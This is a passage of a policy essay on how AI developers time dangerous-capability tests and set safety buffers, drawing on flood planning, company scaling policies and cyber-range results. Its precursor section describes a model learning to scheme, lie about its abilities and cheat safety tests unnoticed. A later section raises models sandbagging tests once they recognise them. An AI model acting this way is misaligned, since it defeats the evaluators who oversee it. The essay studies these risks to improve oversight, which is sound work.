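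They applied it to six sites on the New Zealand coast. For the threshold, they assumed that people could no longer cope once a storm tide with a current 1% chance of occurring in any year came five times in ten years. The trigger is five occurrences in ten years of a smaller flood, with a current annual chance of 5%. The early signal is the same count for a flood with a current annual chance of 18%. Across the sites and sea-level scenarios, the median start of the ten-year period is 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold.

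The trigger therefore gives a median lead time of 11 years. That is enough for a council that can raise a sea wall in eight years, but one that needs 15 years to move a community would have to set its trigger at a more common flood. Even the council with the wall could have too little time, because 11 years is only the median. Stephens and colleagues have only medium confidence (50%) that the trigger will come before the threshold, compared with 80% for the signal. They found it hard to choose a warning that would reliably come in time without coming several decades early.

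The same rule also gave very different amounts of warning elsewhere. In Zanzibar and Cabo San Lucas, Mexico, tides dominate and the highest seas are only slightly above ordinary ones, so a small rise in sea level quickly makes rare floods frequent. The signal, trigger and threshold come close together there, and the signals are already occurring. At Galveston, Texas, where storm surges are large, all three come much later. An AI company that copies another's buffer similarly risks having too little time to respond if its models are improving faster or its safeguards take longer to build.

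Flood planners have two advantages over AI policymakers. Sea-level projections for the next few decades are similar whatever happens to emissions, whereas estimates of AI's doubling time already differ by more than a factor of two. Flood planners also have time to wait for a reliable measurement. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions describes a draft plan by the city of Pacific Grove, California, with a trigger at more than three inches of sea-level rise, averaged over a year. Averaging smooths out storms and seasons, and the sea rises only a few millimetres while the city waits. With a doubling time of 89 days, AI ability would grow about seventeenfold in that year.

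## How much can a model gain between two safety checks?

The last section measured the interval between tests in months, but AI companies' first testing rules measured it mainly in effective compute, so that a company whose models grew faster would also have to test more often. Testing continuously isn't practical, for reasons Anthropic (2023) gave in the first version of its scaling policy. Companies train models in separate runs of a fixed size, and stopping to test a half-trained model takes effort. Serious tests are also slow, because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) to see what it can do. A model can therefore cross a trigger between tests, and the interval limits how far past the trigger it can get.

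### The first intervals

Anthropic promised in 2023 to test for dangerous abilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, including during training. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests were meant to trigger a response before a model became dangerous, with a safety buffer of about sixfold growth in effective compute. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, a model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next.

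OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came three months later, with a shorter interval and no stated buffer. OpenAI would test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. A forecast could also trigger a response. In one example scenario, staff discover a better way of prompting and project that a model in training will reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity within six months. That projection alone is enough to stop work on the model until safeguards are ready. A forecast can give more warning than any test, provided it is correct and executives believe it.

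Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, aimed for a test every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate buffer but did not specify its size. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies as of March 2025. Nine of them specified when or how often to test, while Meta, Cohere and Nvidia did not.

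A multiple of effective compute can be turned into a length of time. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of k in

log k ÷ log g years.

On the estimates from Bengio and colleagues, g is about 15, with a range of 10 to 30.

| Interval | Company | Time to pass at 15x a year | Range (30x to 10x a year) | Last interval in a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | OpenAI, 2023 | 3.1 months | 2.4 to 3.6 months | Days 50 to 100 |
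| 4x | Anthropic, 2023 | 6.1 months | 4.9 to 7.2 months | Days 25 to 100 |
| 6x | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 7.9 months | 6.3 to 9.3 months | Days 17 to 100 |

Under Anthropic's rule, a model could narrowly miss the trigger at one test and then quadruple its effective compute by the next, about six months later. The trigger would then fire, but the sixfold buffer would have shrunk to 1.5, which growth at 15 times a year would use up in nearly eight weeks. Eight weeks is enough for most testing, and Anthropic said the buffer was meant to let training continue safely while staff ran evaluations. But it is less than the 11 weeks that METR's outside review took and the three to 20 months that Anthropic needed for its ASL-3 safeguards. For responses that took longer, the policy relied on a promise to pause, which the company has since dropped.

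Testing every three months left more time to respond than this. At average rates of growth, effective compute only doubles in three months, so a model tested on that schedule would have about five months of buffer left when the trigger fired. At that pace, the calendar rule gave more protection than the compute rule. Google DeepMind's three-month rule would also have required a test well before its sixfold rule.

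Inside a single training run, the compute rule matters more. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and adds the same amount of effective compute each day. The model has used a quarter of its compute by day 25, so the last fourfold increase takes the remaining 75 days. A company with a fourfold rule could test on day 25 and not test again until the run ended. OpenAI's twofold rule would add a test on day 50.

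The eight weeks are also an average over a year in which growth comes in bursts. If the trigger fires at the end of one run and the next run is four times larger and also lasts 100 days, the new model passes 1.5 times the old total on day 38. The company would have five and a half weeks to respond, plus any gap between the runs.

A test in the middle of a run can also mislead. Anthropic warned that a partly trained model hasn't been through the later stages of fine-tuning, and that its performance may not rise in line with compute. It promised some fine-tuning before each mid-run test and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining uncertainty. Passing a test on day 25 is therefore fairly weak evidence about what the model will be able to do on day 100.

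### What the rules require in 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six and removed the fixed sixfold buffer. It explains in the current policy's changelog that testing every three months had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations when they could have been developing better ones. It had also concluded that the science was too immature to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

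Both reasons are plausible, but the change greatly reduced warning time. With the old sixfold buffer, going from three months to six would have cut the warning left after the worst-timed test from about five months to two. Uncertainty about the right size for a buffer is also a poor reason to have no number, since a company that is unsure how much warning it needs would normally leave itself more. Anthropic did keep a substitute, an informal estimate of how further scaling and research would change a model's results.

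The February 2026 rewrite then removed the effective-compute checkpoints. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that three to six months is a long time when new models arrive every two months, though he grants that the separate analyses are meant to fill the gap.

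Anthropic's reports only partly fill the gap between safety checks. They can be six months apart, and effective compute grows nearly fourfold in that time, which is close to the old fourfold interval. A report may also describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so by the time the next one appears, outsiders may be relying on information that is seven months old, and effective compute would have grown nearly fivefold. For an internal model, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the risk is greater, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. Anthropic can test its models more often than it reports on them, and probably does.

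A fixed schedule also adjusts badly if progress speeds up. A footnote in Anthropic's policy explains that doubling the rate of progress would mean two years of growth in one, so a ninefold yearly gain would become 81-fold. By the same reasoning, 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute would become 225-fold. A company that tests at every fourfold gain would then test about every three months without changing its rule, while one that reports every six months would let effective compute grow 15-fold between reports.

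OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025, and its recent documents tie checks to the next step in a model's development or use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company evaluates models and their safeguards at three stages, and a model needs a safety review to advance. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When staff start to use the model internally, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. When OpenAI releases the model to customers, it adds protections against misuse at scale.

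Reviews by stage come just before more people or systems are exposed to the model, which is an advantage over compute intervals. But they don't limit how much a model can gain within a stage. A model might go through several fourfold increases in compute during research before its first review, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues for a check during the research stage: developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument like those already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify it.

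### Does compute predict ability?

Spacing safety checks by effective compute makes sense only if equal steps in compute bring roughly predictable steps in ability. The best evidence that they do comes from scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in text it has not seen. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose over many orders of magnitude, and in the paper's fit each fourfold increase in compute cut loss by about 7%. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on this regularity, tracking effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set.

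Safety tests look for abilities such as writing a working attack, and a 7% improvement in loss is weak evidence that a model has gained them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On arithmetic such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then their scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23. If dangerous abilities arrive like this, a model could score zero on one safety test and be well past the trigger by the next, and knowing the compute at which another company's model jumped would be of limited help in predicting when.

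Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Most of the tests give no credit for a nearly right answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also found that over 92% of the sudden gains on a large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

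A long task shows how this works. Suppose a job has 30 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each fourfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake at any step. (The halving is an assumption, for the sake of the arithmetic.)

| Fourfold increases | Mistakes per step | Chance of finishing all 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 21% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 47% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 69% |

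When a model's mistakes at each step halve steadily from one check to the next, it can go from finishing almost no jobs to finishing a fair share of them in two intervals. Testers could predict that jump by counting mistakes at each step instead of looking only at finished jobs.

This helps anyone setting a trigger, but less than the word "mirage" suggests. Someone trying to bring down a power grid needs the whole attack to work, and the chance of that does climb steeply. Smooth scoring gives early warning only if testers know the steps in advance and can score each one, which is feasible for a known laboratory procedure but much harder for an attack nobody has thought of yet.

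Later work has also supported part of the original claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a particular value, even with smooth scoring. Models of different sizes but equal loss did about equally well. These results suggest that loss is a decent guide to ability in general, but that the threshold for each task has to be found by experiment.

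In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures, which he called log-perplexity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stressed that it wasn't obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

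A company could in principle partly address this problem by using each test to forecast the results of the next. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues took small models that failed at a task, fine-tuned them on it with varying amounts of data, and extrapolated to the point at which larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. They correctly predicted, but only in some cases, whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed. Anthropic's old testing interval covered the same fourfold increase. However, these results come from standard language and mathematics benchmarks, and the method requires someone to identify the dangerous task beforehand.

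### Gains from post-training

A model can also improve a great deal with hardly any extra compute. Developers can fine-tune it, give it tools such as a web browser, prompt it better, or wrap it in software that lets it plan and check its work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same benchmark improvement as each technique. Most of the techniques surveyed matched the gain from more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched the gain from more than a 20-fold increase. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

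One such technique could therefore use up most of a sixfold buffer between two tests. Combined with fourfold growth in compute, it would give a 20-fold gain. A trigger with a buffer that large would have to fire about 13 months before the hazard on the 15-times trend, without allowing any time for the response. This is close to a worst case. Davidson and colleagues measured each technique on the tasks it suited, and a technique that gives a fivefold gain on a mathematics benchmark may do little for hacking. The testers will also have applied the techniques they already know, so only new ones use up the buffer. Anthropic recognised the problem in 2023, which is why it had a three-month rule, and it suggested that more dangerous levels might need larger buffers for the same reason.

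Since 2024, post-training has become a main source of progress. Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's published loss graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

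If this reading is right, it weakens the case for timing safety tests by effective compute, at least when companies track it by loss. A rule requiring a test after each fourfold gain on that measure might have triggered hardly any tests at OpenAI in those three years, while the time horizons of leading models went from minutes to hours. The calendar rule would have triggered nearly all the tests. However, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to measure on. thezvi thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

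Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he acknowledges several weaknesses in his post: developers use different test data, loss doesn't map directly onto tasks, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. A limit on loss would therefore need a separate check for everything developers add after the original training. Counting the compute spent on reinforcement learning would help, but a unit of that compute may not add the same amount of ability as a unit spent on the original training.

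### When the test itself reads low

The last source of apparent gains is incomplete elicitation. A model that seems to have improved sharply since the previous test may have had the ability all along. Anthropic noted that this can happen because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model may fail a test of weapons knowledge by declining to answer, even though someone who removed the refusals could still get the knowledge. The 2023 policy asked testers to use nearly the best techniques available, but conceded that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

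Two of its provisions deal with discovering too late that a test underestimated a model. If a released model turns out to be able to pass the tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. If a model had already passed the hazard level during training, staff would lock down its weights at once and executives would decide whether to delete them.

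The 2024 rewrite replaced the prescribed amount of compute for elicitation with a standard that testers should match the effort they could expect from attackers. The new standard seems better, but what it requires can change after a test, because attackers can use techniques published later. A company can retest a model it still controls whenever a better technique appears, but retesting comes too late if the weights have already been stolen.

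## Can a weaker ability warn of a dangerous one?

Buffers and check intervals rely on testers measuring the dangerous ability itself, but tests of dangerous abilities are slow, expensive and prone to underestimating them. A precursor trigger avoids part of this problem because testers can look for a simpler ability instead.

To build such a trigger, planners can first describe the harm in detail, for instance an amateur using a model to take over a company's whole computer network. Then they list the abilities this requires: mapping the network, exploiting a flaw in one machine, stealing passwords, moving from that machine to others, and following a plan for many hours. Next they put the abilities in the order they expect models to acquire them. Finally they choose the latest ability that still leaves enough time to respond.

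Choosing which weaker ability to use as a warning is the hard part, because even planners who know the order in which models gain abilities don't know how long each step will take. They have to estimate that from the dates when past models reached each step, and they usually have data on only a few models.

### Skills a model can't do without

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) explains in detail how to list and order the abilities. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and they borrow from the event trees that engineers use to trace how an accident at a nuclear plant could unfold. They use "precursor" to mean a "but for" skill, one without which the harm is impossible. Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault and so must be able to pick locks. Lock picking takes skill with tools and knowledge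 of how locks work, which in turn take good hand-eye coordination. Before any of this, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault.

A thief who lacks any one of these skills can't do the burglary, so a test that finds one missing is strong reassurance. Finding that a thief has one of them is much weaker evidence that he can do it. A trigger based on eyesight, for example, would never miss a capable burglar, but it would almost always be a false alarm because nearly everyone can see.

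Pistillo and Stix therefore sort precursors into zones that lead up to a "red line", which is roughly the hazard level, and want a stronger response as a model enters each new zone. They illustrate this with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. At first, the model can reason about itself and about people's power to affect it. Later, it can reason that people oversee it, that its goals differ from theirs, and that they would probably stop it if they found out. Next, it can act covertly and lie about what it can do, and then do both under strong oversight. At the red line, it can cheat safety tests without anyone noticing. This order is only an illustration, and models may not follow it.

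The response they propose for the zones is information sharing. As soon as a developer's own tests found a precursor, it would tell a government AI safety institute, without waiting for the model's release. The institute would guard the information more strictly as the skills got closer to the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would alert its counterparts abroad. This suits an early trigger because a false alarm would lead to little more than an unneeded report. It would also have been a big change from what developers did in 2024. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May of that year and published its safety assessment in August.

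Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) goes further and proposes using precursors to trigger the safeguards in companies' own policies. Some policies already named a few precursors. Anthropic, for example, had listed simpler tasks on the way to a model that could survive and spread by itself, including finding its way around computer systems, gathering resources and copying itself. Pistillo and Stix object that such lists aren't systematic and don't set out how the skills depend on one another. That seems right, because a company that has only a list and finds three of its eight skills can't tell whether its model is close to the dangerous ability or has only picked up the easy skills.

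### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets tripwires at the dangerous abilities themselves, meaning those that could cause a catastrophe unless strong safeguards are in place. He looks for abilities with a plausible route to harm and a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. They should also be likely to arrive fairly soon, and the safeguards against them should be hard to put in place. A company that could add a safeguard in a day would have little need to commit in advance. His six candidates include advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable unknown software flaws, and automating AI research.

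Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that a company could in principle run and base a decision on. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. This trial is too costly to run often, but designers can aim for a cheaper test such that any model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. The cheaper test can then serve as the precursor trigger. Karnofsky thought that most tests in 2024 were much easier than causing the real harm, so they could reassure people while models failed them but would be of little use once models passed.

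METR's template for developers, which set the six-month testing schedule mentioned earlier, tests models in two stages. A developer whose models lag behind the leaders first runs benchmarks that take little effort to run, and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" well below what human experts score. One suggested benchmark is BioLP-Bench, which tests understanding of biology laboratory protocols. Experts average 38.4% on it, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%, so a developer who chose 20% would cross the threshold with a model about as good as GPT-4o. Crossing any threshold starts a much more thorough evaluation. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development until it can.

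At this second stage, the template also has developers publish two scores for their tests. The "early warning threshold" is the score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. The difference between the two scores is a safety buffer, and outsiders can see how large it is.

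Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to show when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a hazard level, before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its buffer. This is closer to the rule for a safe trigger than most company policies get, but it explicitly allows only for the wait between assessments, and a safe trigger must also leave time to build safeguards. Google does apply some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. For abilities beyond the current frontier, however, it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches that level, in which case most of the response would start at the danger point.

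When an alert threshold fires, Google's experts judge how far the model is from the critical level, and if it is still far, they may update the threshold. Updating it is sensible if the test was too easy, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure move a trigger that has just fired. The framework gives no scores that would let outsiders notice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions. No company reached 25% of the marks for defining how much risk it would accept.

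The April version also added Tracked Capability Levels, for harms that are significant but not severe. For example, a model reaches the level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack on that scale. A lesser harm can be a better precursor than an isolated skill, because safeguards against the lesser harm are worth having even if the greater one never follows. Google has no such level for cyberattacks.

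### When a test can no longer rule the danger out

Precursor tests are much better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. Suppose, for illustration, that experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the precursor test 95% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous drops below 2% if it fails the test and rises to 44% if it passes. At 44%, a company that waits for proof would do nothing, while a company using a "cannot rule out" standard would start putting safeguards in place.

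METR's template applies this standard to every dangerous ability. A developer must add the safeguards or halt unless it has reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Google builds the standard into one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when it is aware enough of its situation, and skilled enough at evading basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's 2025 biology safeguards and OpenAI's stricter controls on Astra started on the same basis.

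The standard works only if testers try hard to make the model pass. METR's template, like Anthropic's 2024 policy, calls for them to match the effort an attacker might make. If weak elicitation meant that a dangerous model passed only 70% of the time in the example above, a model that failed would still have a nearly 10% chance of being dangerous.

A company also needs harder tests in reserve. Once its models pass every easy test, it can't rule out the danger again until somebody builds a harder one, and until then the trigger will stay on whether or not the models are dangerous.

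### How much warning did cyber abilities give?

Cybersecurity is a good place to check the method, because testers have run the same tests on many models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses short tasks, in which a model has to break into a single system and retrieve hidden text, and cyber ranges, in which it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the range. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones to see how far a model gets even if it doesn't finish.

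Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level short tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

An average of 16 steps out of 32 was already a late warning. If every step were equally hard and a model had to complete each before starting the next, a model averaging 16 steps would succeed at about 95% of the steps it tried and finish the whole attack about one time in five. Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, so some later steps were probably harder than the rest, but a modest improvement was enough to get past them.

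In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least that wide in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial-equipment range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wasn't far behind Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and AISI's May figure was three.

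Neither range had anyone defending it, so AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building it took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

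OpenAI's risk levels are a second series of steps. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The next level, Critical, came with Astra.

| Warning sign | What followed | Warning |
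|---|---|---|
| First expert-level short tasks, April 2025 | Whole attack on an undefended network, April 2026 | About 12 months |
| Half the steps of that attack on average, February 2026 | The whole attack, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Whole attack on an undefended network, April 2026 | Release of Astra, which can take over a hardened network, September 2026 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI's High level, February 2026 | Critical level not ruled out, August 2026; confirmed, September 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

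All four gaps are longer than the 27 days OpenAI took to strengthen existing safeguards for Astra. A new set of safeguards took Anthropic somewhere between three and 20 months, and only the first gap offers much assurance of enough time for that. None is close to the two to five years needed to protect a model's weights from the most capable states.

These gaps also make the method look better than it is, because they are measured from the models' dates, and people learned of the abilities later. AISI published the Zero Energy result 89 days after customers began to get Astra. It had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August after agents in one of its tests acted against real people, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed about 1 October. The pause roughly coincided with the weeks in which OpenAI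 was deciding how dangerous Astra was. Customers received a version with safeguards that AISI had switched off for its tests, so the late result didn't by itself expose anyone. But it gave no notice to companies that needed to harden their networks.

OpenAI's High rating gave it six months' notice, but it still had to pause some of its work on Astra in August. The rating had led OpenAI to strengthen protections against misuse by customers, while the Critical level also covers development. A precursor trigger needs to commit a company to preparing for the next level, but the High rating seems to have led OpenAI mostly to add the safeguards for the High level itself.

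For everyone outside the leading companies, a closed model's result is an early warning of what open-weight models may be able to do later. Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's safeguards, because the weights are published. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that these models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. By July 2026, it found that the gap had narrowed, though it cautioned that open models might not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do repeat them, a network owner who reads about a closed model's attack on a test range may have less than six months before criminals can use a similar model.

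### Where the warning breaks down

Models don't always find tasks difficult in the same order people do, so a weaker ability may not appear before a dangerous one. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, sorts its FrontierCyber challenges by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Chance may partly explain why both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium, but a trigger set on the Medium challenges would have given no warning of either model's ability on the Hard ones.

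If a dangerous ability truly requires another skill (a "but for" skill), a model can't gain the ability first. But it is hard to prove that a skill is necessary, since a model may find another route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the two Astra models attacked Zero Energy's hardened services by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. A list of precursors that experts drew up from familiar attacks could easily have missed this route.

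Abilities can also arrive together, or so close together that a trigger on one gives no useful notice of the next. UC Today points out that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level short tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and did better than them only on the long attack. That one of the three would be the first to finish the long attack could not have been predicted from their short-task scores. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded every time. Waiting for a new model's release isn't a safe trigger either, because the Mythos Preview that solved Cooling Tower was a later version of a model AISI had already tested.

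Tests saturate, meaning models do so well that scores no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Only six of the short tasks from which AISI estimates its cyber time horizons take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had limited how much text the model could process on each task, and without that limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but only 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws. A trigger based on the public test would have been on permanently. Harder tests also take time to build. If each cyber range takes AISI five months to build, and models need about five months to reach the next level of difficulty, AISI has to start on a new range before models have solved the current one.

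A precursor test may be only weakly related to the harm it is meant to warn of. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching the network, and AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test could also understate the danger, since AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide would improve the results.

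Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A company that had taken the failure to rule out such attacks would have had to reverse that conclusion in May.

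Models are getting better at recognising tests, which could undermine all of these triggers. In Pistillo and Stix's illustration, a model learns to lie about its abilities before it reaches the red line for scheming. Its low scores on tests of hacking or biology would then also be suspect, because it might be failing on purpose. The trigger for scheming therefore has to fire before models can deceive their testers, and companies need it in place before they rely on any other precursor. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to a model's internals, because a model's awareness of being tested can undermine safety assessments. That access would give evaluators some evidence besides the model's own answers.

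## When should a trigger watch the speed of progress?

Every level trigger depends on a doubling time that somebody chose when writing the rule. If growth then speeds up, a company can follow its rule exactly and still respond too late. In the earlier example of a 160-hour hazard and a six-month response, a doubling time of four months puts the trigger at 57 hours. If the doubling time falls to two months, the trigger belongs at 20 hours, and a company still waiting for 57 will have three months to do six months of work. A rate trigger can detect the faster growth and show a planner that a buffer has become too small while models are still well below the level trigger.

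The speed of progress alone is a poor guide to how close the danger is. If models went from doing one-minute tasks to ten-minute tasks in a month, they would have improved very quickly without threatening anyone. A trigger based on the rate of progress therefore needs to be paired with one based on the level of capability. When the rate trigger is met, the sensible response is usually to revise the buffers, test more often or slow down.

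### Caps, alarms and recalculated triggers

A growth cap requires developers to slow down whenever a measured ability grows faster than a set limit, which stops the doubling time in the buffer formula from shrinking. The closest to a worked-out proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under one of its options, the US government would make AI companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Officials would measure the strongest models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares in response.

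The group thinks a weakness of fixed shares is that most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the group's separate plan for international coordination, nations would cap growth at one doubling a year through tradable permits for compute. Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure ability, but better algorithms would let ability grow faster than the number of chips.

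People who favour a speed limit disagree about where to set it. The policy writer Dean Ball signed an open letter calling for a slower pace, but *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes him as wanting a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A cap at that rate would take effect only if progress sped up considerably. Another person quoted in the piece likes the idea of a limit but has no idea how to measure it.

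A trend alarm compares recent growth with earlier growth and fires when the trend has changed, but it does not limit anyone. Anthropic's speed threshold, which depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled, is a trend alarm.

A recalculated trigger is a level trigger that the planner updates every few months by putting a new doubling time into the formula T = H × 2^(−L/d). Google's movable alert thresholds are a loose version of this. The new trigger may be lower than the level existing models have already reached. If a company's best model is at 30 hours when the estimated doubling time drops from four months to two, the trigger falls from 57 hours to 20, which the model has already passed. The hazard is then less than five months away, so safeguards that take six months will arrive about five weeks late.

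A company that recalculates its trigger should also commit in advance to a formula and a data source, so that it can't raise the trigger just because it is inconvenient. It seems wise to lower the trigger as soon as a speed-up looks likely but to raise it only after a slowdown has lasted, since responding late is worse than responding early.

### How quickly can anyone spot a change of speed?

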